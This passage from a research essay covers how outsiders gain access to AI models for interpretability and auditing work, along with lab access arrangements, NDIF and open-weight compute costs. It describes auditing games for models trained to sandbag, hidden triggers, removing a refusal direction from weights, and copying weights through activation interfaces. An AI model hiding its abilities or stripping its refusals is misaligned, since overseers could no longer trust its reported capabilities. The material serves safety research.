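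But reading activations doesn't guarantee success either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. One team trained several models to hide an ability and others to have only harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to tell them apart without knowing how each was trained. It misjudged most of the models, even with probes for deception. The probes did better than reading transcripts, but the quirks also triggered them.

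The auditors did somewhat better once they could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the harmless ones, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Casper and colleagues had listed fine-tuning among the advantages of deeper access because it can reveal dormant abilities, and this result partly supports that claim. A fine-tuning interface would be enough for that kind of training.

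### Planted faults and natural ones

How researchers train a secret into a model can determine which method finds it. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models almost entirely on conversations that involved the secret. The models' activations were then always biased towards the secret, which made white-box tools look unrealistically good at finding the word. For the final version, they added ten times as many unrelated conversations. White-box tools then brought little or no improvement on the word model when auditors asked for the secret directly.

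AuditBench has a similar problem in the other direction. Plain-text completion worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, succeeding in more than 80% of runs. Those models had seen the behaviour described in plain text, so asking them to continue plain text could lead them to reproduce the descriptions. A mistake in the training data also taught many of the first AuditBench models an unintended behaviour, writing the user's next message after their own reply, so Sheshadri and colleagues had to retrain them and repeat the experiments.

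*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used models that already withhold information, instead of planting secrets in them. Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but the models sometimes answer truthfully, which shows that they contain the facts. The researchers chose 90 questions, collected more than 1,500 true facts about them and sampled ten replies per question from two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

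Three methods produced truthful answers most reliably: plain-text completion, showing the model examples of honest answers, and fine-tuning it on honest answers about unrelated subjects. Steering was less reliable. The best methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, though none removed every false answer. Asking the censored model to judge its own replies detected lies nearly as well as asking an uncensored model to judge them. Linear probes were about as accurate and took less computing.

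This result agrees with those on planted secrets, but the choice of questions affected it. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered falsely and sometimes truthfully over those the models always refused. On the refused questions, the researchers expect that a white-box method would have won easily by finding the direction in the activations that corresponds to refusal and removing it from the weights. Developers also train censorship into a model on purpose, so it may not resemble a fault that arises by accident.

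The people who build the tools often build the tests too. For the NLA audit, Anthropic supplied the altered model, the NLA, the agents and the grader. Its researchers found that an earlier grader gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. They added a clause to the grader's instructions and adjusted them until the grades matched their own judgements of 22 reports, then stopped changing the grader before applying it to all the runs. The change was reasonable because the old rules favoured evidence from training data, but it also helped their new method. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem with its first auditing agents, which it developed and tested on the same game.

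The tests aren't independent of one another either. Samuel Marks led the original game and co-wrote the work on Anthropic's agents, AuditBench, the NLA audit, the sandbagging game and both studies of concealed knowledge. Several of these results went against their authors' own methods, which makes deliberate bias less likely. Aidan Ewart helped introduce SAEs for language models in 2023 and then co-led AuditBench, which found them of little use. Still, a small group with similar ideas about what a hidden fault looks like could make the same mistake in every test.

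Other groups can check much of this work, because the AuditBench models and the secret-keeping models are public. They could also give matched groups of auditors the weights, the data, both or neither, which would be the best way to separate the effects of the two kinds of access. Repeating the NLA audit on the altered Haiku would require Anthropic's cooperation, since the model is closed.

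## Can controlled access to closed models give outsiders what they need?

Anthropic could let outsiders repeat the NLA audit without releasing the altered Haiku's weights. It could keep the model on its own machines, run experiments that outsiders send in, and return the results. Researchers call this structured access. A university-led team has built a system that works this way, but it serves only open-weight models.

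### From an API to a research API

Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* (2022) described structured access as a way to let people use and study a model while preventing misuse and leaks. The first example was GPT-3's API, which let OpenAI watch how customers used the model and cut off anyone who broke its rules. OpenAI could not have done this after publishing the weights. Shevlane wanted developers to go further and asked whether outsiders could do detailed interpretability research without receiving the weights. Outsiders would submit code and get results back, much as researchers can analyse health records without seeing them. Shevlane also suggested special logins for researchers, access to checkpoints, and a neutral body to decide which uses to allow.

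Bucknall and Trager worked out what controlled access would need to provide. They divided access into five kinds: sampling replies, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and obtaining background material such as training data. They recorded which kinds 66 AI safety papers had used. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Fourteen studied models that the researchers or their employers had built, nine used open models, and two mixed several kinds of access. The sample favours company research because the search began with the publications of five AI laboratories, but the interviews also suggest that current APIs are not enough. One researcher said that interpretability required "everything", including full access to the model's code, and that nobody could yet provide this through an API.

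Even so, the research API that Bucknall and Trager recommend leaves out activations and weights. It would offer token probabilities, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models, and more information about training. They excluded the internals because these were sensitive and the methods that used them were immature. But outsiders need access to the internals of closed models to develop methods on them, so they can't wait for access until the methods are mature. The immaturity argument has also weakened since 2023, now that companies run probes on live traffic.

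Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, wrote for a different purpose. They wanted to help companies, regulators and evaluators (outsiders who test models for dangerous abilities) agree on what access a test requires. Besides access to the model, they consider how much the company tells evaluators about it and how long the evaluators have. They propose three levels:

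| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Practice in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query it, read its reasoning, use versions without safety training, switch off filters | The minimum under the EU's code of practice, in their reading |
| 2 | Also fine-tune it, see token probabilities, control sampling | Companies had offered parts of this |
| 3 | Also read and change activations, take gradients | No known trial by outside evaluators on a closed model |

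Most interpretability methods need level 3 access. Charnock and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can't replace another, and that some hidden triggers would be very hard to find from outputs, even with the full training data. The NLA audit is a partial counterexample, since searching the training text could be enough there.

### How NNsight and NDIF run an experiment

The working system combines NNsight, a free programming library for describing experiments, with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example in which a researcher runs Llama 3.1 8B on the prompt "The truth is the". The researcher wants to know what happens if three particular neurons in one layer become strongly active. They write a few lines of Python that set those neurons' activations to 10 and mark the model's output to be saved.

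Before running the code, NNsight records it as an intervention graph, a diagram of the calculations and the points where they connect to the model. Connections called getters carry values from the model into the researcher's calculations, and setters carry results back. The graph can't contain loops, so a researcher can't use a value from a late layer to change an earlier one in the same run. The earlier layer has already finished by then.

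NNsight then sends the graph to NDIF, which already has the model in memory. The server runs the model layer by layer, carries out the researcher's calculations at the marked points, and returns only the saved values. In the example, the altered model completes the prompt with "lie" instead of "truth".

NDIF lets many researchers use one copy of a model at once. To keep their experiments separate, it accepts only operations on an approved list and blocks direct access to the weights. Users can still simulate a change to the weights for their own experiment. Anthropic's internal equivalent, Garçon, runs any code its users write. This is more flexible, but it makes sharing a copy unsafe, so each user needs their own.

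Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts, comparing NDIF with a private copy of each model on a machine with four H100 GPUs. The models had up to 66 billion weights. Loading a private copy took longer for larger models. NDIF's models were already loaded, but sending the request over the network added a roughly constant delay. NDIF was faster for models with about 3 billion weights or more.

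That advantage depends on how often the researcher has to load the model. On the private machine, Llama 3.1 8B took about 6 seconds to load and a third of a second to patch. Someone who loads it once and runs a thousand experiments will hardly notice the loading time, but would notice a network delay on every remote request. For long sessions, NDIF's main benefit is that researchers don't need their own hardware to run the model.

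Sharing one copy of a large model among many projects can save a lot of money. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so in practice it needs two servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each. At $3 per GPU-hour, a private copy would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 for a month of continuous use. NDIF, which shares models this way, is free to researchers because the US National Science Foundation and other funders pay for it.

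Running the calculations on the server that hosts the model also avoids sending activations over the network. Petals, an earlier system, splits a model among volunteers' computers and sends activations to the researcher, who changes them and sends them back. It was as fast as NDIF at ordinary text generation but much slower at patching. The residual stream for a 1,000-token prompt in Llama 3.3 70B is about 1.3 gigabytes at 2 bytes per number. Sending all of it would take 22 seconds over the 60-megabyte-per-second connection used in the test. If the server does the calculation, it may need to return only one probability.

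Researchers can use NDIF to read and change a large model's activations without having its weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could run the same software for closed models and encourage them to do so. The obstacle is that developers have several reasons to refuse.

### Stolen weights and trade secrets

A service that blocks direct access to the weights can still reveal them. Each layer multiplies vectors by fixed matrices of weights. If a researcher can choose the input to one of these multiplications and read the output, setting one number to 1 and the rest to 0 gives one column of the matrix. Repeating this for every position gives the whole matrix. Bucknall and Trager also warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximate the weights without much difficulty.

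*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes limiting how much data users can download. A limit would slow down direct theft of the weights. It would also slow down an attacker who copies a matrix column by column, because that means downloading as many numbers as the matrix contains. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per weight, so stealing it at one gigabyte a day would take about five and a half years. Bau thinks the limit could be low enough that a theft would take all the users' combined bandwidth for months or years, which the provider would notice.

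A download limit would affect some interpretability methods much more than others. A researcher could download the 14 megabytes of Kimi K2 activations needed for a probe and train the probe at home. Under a limit of one gigabyte a day, downloading Goodfire's 33 terabytes of activations from one layer of that model would take 90 years, so anyone who wanted to train a dictionary would need permission to do it on the developer's chips.

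Trade secrets are harder to protect because they can be very small. A researcher can learn the model's width from a single activation and its number of layers from a list of the places where an experiment can connect. One researcher interviewed by Bucknall and Trager thought any useful interface would reveal this kind of information. Developers treat it as valuable. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-4's size and architecture, citing both competition and safety.

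The usual answer is to admit only trusted researchers and have them sign confidentiality agreements. Charnock and colleagues add safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire, logs of everything a visitor does, and supervised rooms for reading documents. These measures reduce the risk, but outside groups still have to protect the secrets they are given. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

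### Staff time and the choice of critics

Safeguards also take up the company's time. Employees have to vet applicants, maintain the interface and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may have few people with the right experience. They suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and adopting common standards, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate access from scratch each time. A service like NDIF might reduce the work per project, because many researchers would use one interface, but it would need chips that the company could otherwise use to serve customers or train models.

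A company that controls access can also choose who studies its models. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that the companies could favour research that matched their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. The companies could also suspend researchers' accounts for breaking the terms of service, even if the researchers were testing a model's safety. Few of the companies had a good appeals process. Harrington and Vermeulen want policymakers to create a programme in which an independent body decides who gets access.

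Anthropic's treatment of METR is some evidence against the fear that companies will exclude their critics. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the small sample and the wording of a staff survey the report relied on. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access a few months later. But METR is well known, and excluding it would have attracted attention, so the case doesn't show how a company would treat an unknown doctoral student who wanted to publish something equally unwelcome.

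Several proposals would take the choice of who gets access away from the developer. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board independent of the company's own research, and Bau suggests neutral hosts with no interest in competing with developers. A neutral host would need a copy of the weights, however, so the developer would have to trust one more organisation with them.

### Methods the designers didn't expect

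Bucknall and Trager warn that seemingly minor choices in the design of a research API can strongly affect the research people do with it. Suppose a company offered ready-made probes and a list of active dictionary features, but no raw activations. Outsiders could check many known properties, but they could not have invented the logit lens, because nostalgebraist needed the vectors from the middle of the network and a way to pass them through the model's final step.

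NDIF is less restrictive because its users combine basic mathematical operations instead of choosing from a list of methods. NNsight supports all 217 fundamental operations of PyTorch, the programming library that most researchers use for neural networks. A user would need only a few lines of code to write the logit lens.

Methods that involve a lot of training would be harder to invent this way. NNsight can express a training loop, but training a sparse autoencoder on billions of activations could occupy a shared service for days. A natural language autoencoder needs two trainable copies of the model, which a single shared, unchanging copy can't provide. Weight-sparse transformers require training a new model, so access to a finished one wouldn't help. Anthropic's staff don't face the same limits with Garçon because they can run any code on their own copy of the model.

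The approval process can exclude new methods even if the interface allows them. Bucknall and Trager recommend giving researchers only the minimum access that their proposed project needs. That suits an audit with a clear goal, but someone exploring a model's activations may not be able to say in advance which ones they need or what they expect to find. A pseudonymous blogger would also have trouble passing a vetting process.

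A developer could allow for this by giving approved researchers a monthly quota of computation and downloads to use as they wish, within the security limits. Shevlane's special logins could work like this. The developer would still have to decide whom to approve, but not whether each idea was promising.

### Who gets inside today

Outside access to closed models has grown quickly, but mostly for people who assess risks.

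| Who | Developer | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| UK and US government institutes | OpenAI and Anthropic | Versions of safety classifiers, their scores and details of other safeguards |
| METR, September 2026 | Anthropic | An API with visible reasoning for 10 business days |
| One METR employee, early 2026 | Anthropic | Three weeks testing the systems that monitor its AI agents |
| One METR and one Redwood Research employee, October 2026 | OpenAI | Three weeks doing the same at OpenAI |
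| Six METR employees, from autumn 2026 | Anthropic | Company laptops, office space and internal tools |

In 2025, METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, working mainly from documents. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In 2026, METR worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic on a larger study, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR also continued to run shorter tests before models were released. In the September test of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and used the API to add a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

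The largest change came in October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Anthropic can't block METR's publications but can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. Under the same terms, METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that access isn't enough without expertise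 and tests that others can repeat.

Academics who want to study activations have gained much less. Some developers offer researchers cheaper use of their APIs, but this doesn't include access to the models' internals. Academics usually have to join the company, at least temporarily, to study a closed model's internals. Anthropic's fellowship programme makes that possible, but the company chooses its fellows, and they aren't outsiders while they work with it.

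Current rules do little to change this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they meet the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Yet outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week. The code also provides for access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to their written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues read it as allowing developers to offer activations to make tests more reliable, but not requiring this to meet the minimum, though they acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement.

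Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Developers would then no longer choose all their own examiners. But the evaluators' job is to judge whether a model is dangerous, and they and the company may not have time for a researcher who wants to test an unproven way of reading activations.

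### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows that an outsider can learn a lot about a company, though little of the evidence may reach anyone else. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, and METR accepted no payment. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

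METR could share its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, whereas its October announcement allowed redactions only in fixed categories. The company said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

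The access still led to a public correction. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report could not have made that argument with the same figures.

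This arrangement can work for a risk assessment because readers mainly need a conclusion from someone they trust. A new interpretability method is useful to other researchers only if they can repeat it, which requires details such as which layer it reads and how to scale the activations. A company that treats its architecture as secret may remove some of those details. Anthropic avoided this problem with its natural language autoencoders by releasing versions for open models. An outsider with controlled access could likewise test an idea on a closed model, then publish a version that others can run on an open one.

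## Do open-weight models remove the constraint?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can read its activations without passing a vetting process or letting a company redact the results. If open-weight models were as capable as closed ones and cheap to run, outsiders would have much less need for controlled access. The best open-weight models have come close in capability to the best publicly available closed ones, but they have grown too large for most university groups to run.

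### The gap in capability

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, it finds when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score on a combined benchmark index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

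The gap has not steadily narrowed. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026.

Other measures put open models further behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Models may do better on public benchmarks because their training data included similar questions, so the private figure could be closer to the real gap.

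A lag of a few months makes little difference to most interpretability research. The median open model in recent language-processing papers has 8 billion weights, so it trails the best closed models by much more than Kimi K3.1 Pro does. The lag matters more to researchers studying behaviours that appear only in the newest models. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Company staff can study those models before release, but outsiders can't even prompt them.

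### Holding Kimi K3 in memory

Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them on each token, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). All the weights have to be in memory because any of them might be needed for the next token.

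The cloud company Hyperstack used 32 GPUs to run Kimi K3, according to its *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). It measured the download at 1,561 gigabytes, so 20 A100 or H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each would have enough total memory to hold it. However, the usual software gives every GPU an equal slice of each layer, so the number of GPUs has to divide both the model's 96 attention heads and its width of 7,168. Sixteen divides both, but each GPU would have to hold about 98 gigabytes, which is too much. The next number that divides both is 32.

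| Hardware | Can it hold Kimi K3? |
|---|---|
| Four 80-gigabyte A100s | No, they hold about a fifth of the weights |
| One server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s | No, it holds about two-fifths |
| One server with eight H200s | Only in a compressed version |
| One server with eight B300s | Barely |
| Sixteen B200s | Yes |
| Thirty-two H100s | Yes, with about 40% of the memory left over |

The figures for Nvidia's newer B300 and B200 chips come from *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide by the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models. The compressed version is QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, which stores most of the model at about 2.5 bits per weight instead of about 4. Compression changes the weights slightly, so researchers would need to check any finding from the compressed version in the original.

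Hyperstack paid $64 an hour for its 32 GPUs, a discounted rate under which the provider can take the machines back. A month of continuous use would cost about $46,000.

Kimi K3 takes up about twice as much memory as Llama 3.1 405B but needs less computation to run. It has seven times as many weights, but Moonshot stores most of them in 4 bits instead of 16, and the model uses only about a quarter as many weights on each token as Llama does. Repeating Goodfire's harvest of 3 billion tokens on Kimi K3 and training a million-feature dictionary on one layer would take about 2,200 GPU-hours at the same effective speed, or $4,500 at Hyperstack's price. A university group might find that much money, but it would have more trouble getting 32 connected GPUs at once and finding someone who can modify the software that runs them.

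Researchers will also have to adapt methods they developed on older models to Kimi K3's design. The logit lens depends on every layer adding to the same residual stream, but each layer in Kimi K3 receives a learned mixture of the totals from up to eight earlier blocks of layers and the current one. Of its 93 layers, 69 use a form of attention that compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, so researchers can't simply read off which earlier token such a layer attended to, as they can in GPT-2. In addition, the serving software is built to generate text, not to compute gradients.

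### What university researchers have

The estimate that a typical academic can use about four GPUs comes from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. Respondents could typically keep those GPUs for days at a time. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre chips. And 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't run one job across several servers, so it couldn't run Kimi K3 on H100s, however many the institution owned. One respondent called the single-server limit "a bummer" for anyone who wanted to fit a model of more than 7 billion weights.

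The survey is small and more than two years old, and its respondents were recruited through social media, Slack and word of mouth. But the hardware reported in 2025 conference papers points to a similar typical set-up.

Access to GPUs varies widely around the average. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 15 of the 229 respondents who answered the question about GPUs had access to about 86% of all the GPUs reported. That survey included people in industry, but access also varies among universities. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents taught at a college whose only GPUs were four gaming chips in a desktop computer. Another expected that Swiss universities would share 10,000 H100s.

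Even a leading interpretability laboratory may not have enough computing power. According to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), David Bau's group at Northeastern University develops methods on workstations with about one 48-gigabyte GPU per researcher, then moves larger experiments to a handful of shared servers with eight A100s each. A 48-gigabyte GPU can hold an 8-billion-weight model with plenty of room to spare, which may be one reason models of that size are so popular.

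### Public computing

The main US programme for researchers who need more computing power is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024. It gives them time on public supercomputers and credits from companies. The US National Science Foundation, which coordinates the programme, reports more than 800 research projects so far.

NAIRR has machines large enough for Kimi K3. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists one with 456 H100s and another with 608 of Nvidia's related Grace Hopper chips, and it includes better AI interpretability among the programme's priorities. An earlier presentation, *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), gives as an example of an excellent request one for 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 32 GPUs for 65 days.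 A Kimi K3 dictionary would need an estimated 2,200 GPU-hours, less than a twentieth of that request.

A researcher with such an award could therefore do serious work on the largest open models, but there isn't enough computing time for everyone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's machines were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s and that AI projects had about 3.3 million GPU or node hours on them. That would cover about 66 requests of 50,000 hours.

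Applying also takes time. Reviewers look at proposals about once a month, and applicants may wait three months for a decision and up to three more weeks for an account. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026 and announced its successor in October, so someone who applied when the weights came out could have received a decision just as a better model replaced the one they wanted to study. Applicants for small start-up awards get a decision within two weeks, but the awards last at most three months. All users must work at an eligible organisation in the United States.

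National computing resources don't necessarily reach the researchers who have the least computing power. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on shared US systems, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. Applicants have to show that their team is ready to work at the scale they request, which is easier for groups that already have large machines.

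In September 2026, NSF set up a permanent centre to run NAIRR. Bruch (2026) reports that the centre's award is worth $35 million over five years. The centre will run the website, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply computers. This should make existing machines easier to use, but the award is mainly for operations and won't add many chips.

Researchers can also avoid the memory problem by using NDIF, but only for the models that the service chooses to host.

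### Using tools that others have trained

Someone without the compute to train a dictionary may be able to download one, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 or the sparse autoencoders that Alibaba has released for its Qwen models. Neuronpedia lets people explore features in a browser, and Anthropic has published natural language autoencoders for several open models.

These tools can reduce the hardware a project needs from a cluster to a single GPU. Anthropic used 16 GPUs to train the natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B. To use it, a researcher only needs to collect an activation from the original model and give it to the half of the autoencoder that writes descriptions. Each of these two networks takes up about 54 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight, so a researcher can run them one after the other on one 80-gigabyte GPU.

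Kantamneni and colleagues' classification tests and AuditBench both used dictionaries that other groups had trained and paid for. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the dictionaries helped little with classification, so a company that releases a tool doesn't control what others conclude from it.

The available tools can still influence which models people study, even though other models may suit the question better. One group chose Gemma-3-27B partly because it already had public dictionaries. Anyone who wants to use Gemma Scope 2's full cross-layer transcoders has to study one of the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

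A published tool also reflects its makers' decisions about what to look for. DeepMind chose the layers, the number of features and the training text. If a researcher trains the model further, the dictionary may have no feature for what the model newly learns, as may have happened in AuditBench.

These individual cases don't show how much tools have narrowed the range of models researchers study. GPT-2 small and Pythia were popular before anyone released large sets of dictionaries. A better test would compare the change in the number of papers on Gemma after each dictionary release with the change for similar models that had no dictionaries. Some concentration is useful, because groups that study the same model can check one another's results and test new methods against known answers.

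### What the weights leave out

Weights contain no record of how a model learned something. NVIDIA (2026) lists the size, sources and labelling of Kimi K3's training data as undisclosed. If Kimi K3 answered English questions in Russian, as an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did, an outsider could examine its activations and guess at the cause, but couldn't search the training examples for bad translations the way Anthropic did. Michaelov and colleagues likewise say that explaining a model's behaviour from its internals may also require its data or code.

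Bharadwaj and Kirk were able to link OLMo 3's mentions of tests to particular stages of training because OLMo's data and checkpoints are open. With Kimi K3, they could have counted the mentions in the finished model but not traced their origin.

Pythia's developers released the training text in its original order, so researchers can test a mechanism more directly by removing something from the data, retraining the model and checking whether the mechanism still appears. Khandelwal and colleagues timed individual training steps to estimate how long retraining would take. Pythia-1B originally took three days on 64 GPUs, but with more efficient software, four A100s could retrain it in 18 days. The 410-million-weight version would take 12 days and the 6.9-billion-weight version 170, so this approach is practical for academics only on small models.

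Trott's study of attention heads that attend to the previous token also relied on Pythia's repeated training runs. This behavior appeared after the models had trained on about 2 billion of their 300 billion tokens. In the larger models, it appeared earlier, rose faster and became stronger. Someone with only the final weights could have found these heads but not traced how they developed.

Researchers therefore have to choose between openness and capability. OLMo 3's largest version has 32 billion weights, about a ninetieth as many as Kimi K3. Outsiders trying to explain a very capable model's behavior can examine the finished network, but usually not the process that produced it.

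### From open models to closed ones

Suppose a researcher finds a mechanism in Kimi K3 and wants to know whether Claude has it too. Trott argues that the field has no agreed theory for deciding this, partly because it isn't clear what "the same mechanism" means. It could mean that components in the two models do the same job, or that they also appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to the same kinds of components or correspond to similar geometric patterns.

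Induction heads pass several of these tests. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, with similar development, connections and relative depth. The previous-token heads in Trott's experiment do less well, because their positions varied even between copies of the same model. It is therefore safer to predict that Claude has such heads than to predict their layer.

Trott also cites a hypothesis that models represent the world more similarly as they get larger and train on more data. If this is right, Kimi K3 is a better guide to Claude than Pythia is. But Kimi K3's unusual attention layers could make it a worse guide, and outsiders can't tell whether they do because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's design.

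An outsider can test part of the claim through an API. For example, they could send a closed model the kind of long lists that caused mistakes in Gao and colleagues' sparse model, which tracked nesting by averaging. The same errors would be some evidence of a similar mechanism, but other mechanisms can also fail on long lists. Only the developer, or someone it gives access to, could determine whether the mechanism is the same by examining the model's internals.

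Methods have transferred between models more reliably than findings about particular components. Sparse autoencoders, for example, worked on Claude 3 Sonnet after researchers developed them on very small models. Open models are therefore useful for developing methods even when their mechanisms differ from those of closed models. Outsiders can also discover methods that work only on very capable models more easily now than when GPT-2 was the best model they could download.

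### The dispute over releasing weights

The main objection to open release is that a developer can't take the weights back, whereas a company that offers an API can close the account of anyone who misuses it. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without filters and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Interpretability can make this easier, since removing the refusal direction from the weights is as useful to an attacker as to an auditor.

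Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a recent example of the danger. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the source code but had not yet shipped them to users, so an attacker could learn about a weakness while most people were still exposed.

Supporters of open release reply that its risks should be compared with what attackers could do anyway. Closed models usually gain the same abilities months earlier, and their filters sometimes fail. Defenders can use open models too, and in the Firefox case they could reduce the risk by shipping fixes sooner. Outside safety research also depends heavily on published weights, which let other groups check results such as AuditBench's.

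The reply is convincing for small and medium-sized models, which most interpretability research uses and which add relatively little to what an attacker can already do. It is weaker for the most capable models. A lead of three or four months gives defenders little time to prepare for a capability that anyone will soon be able to use without filters, and few academics can run these models anyway. If governments restricted only the largest releases, most current interpretability research could continue, but researchers couldn't study behaviour that smaller models don't show unless developers offered controlled access.

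A model's size is a bigger obstacle for academics than for attackers. Renting 32 GPUs from Hyperstack for a day costs about $1,500, which a criminal group could easily afford. A doctoral student may need the same machines for months, and most academics have no cloud budget.
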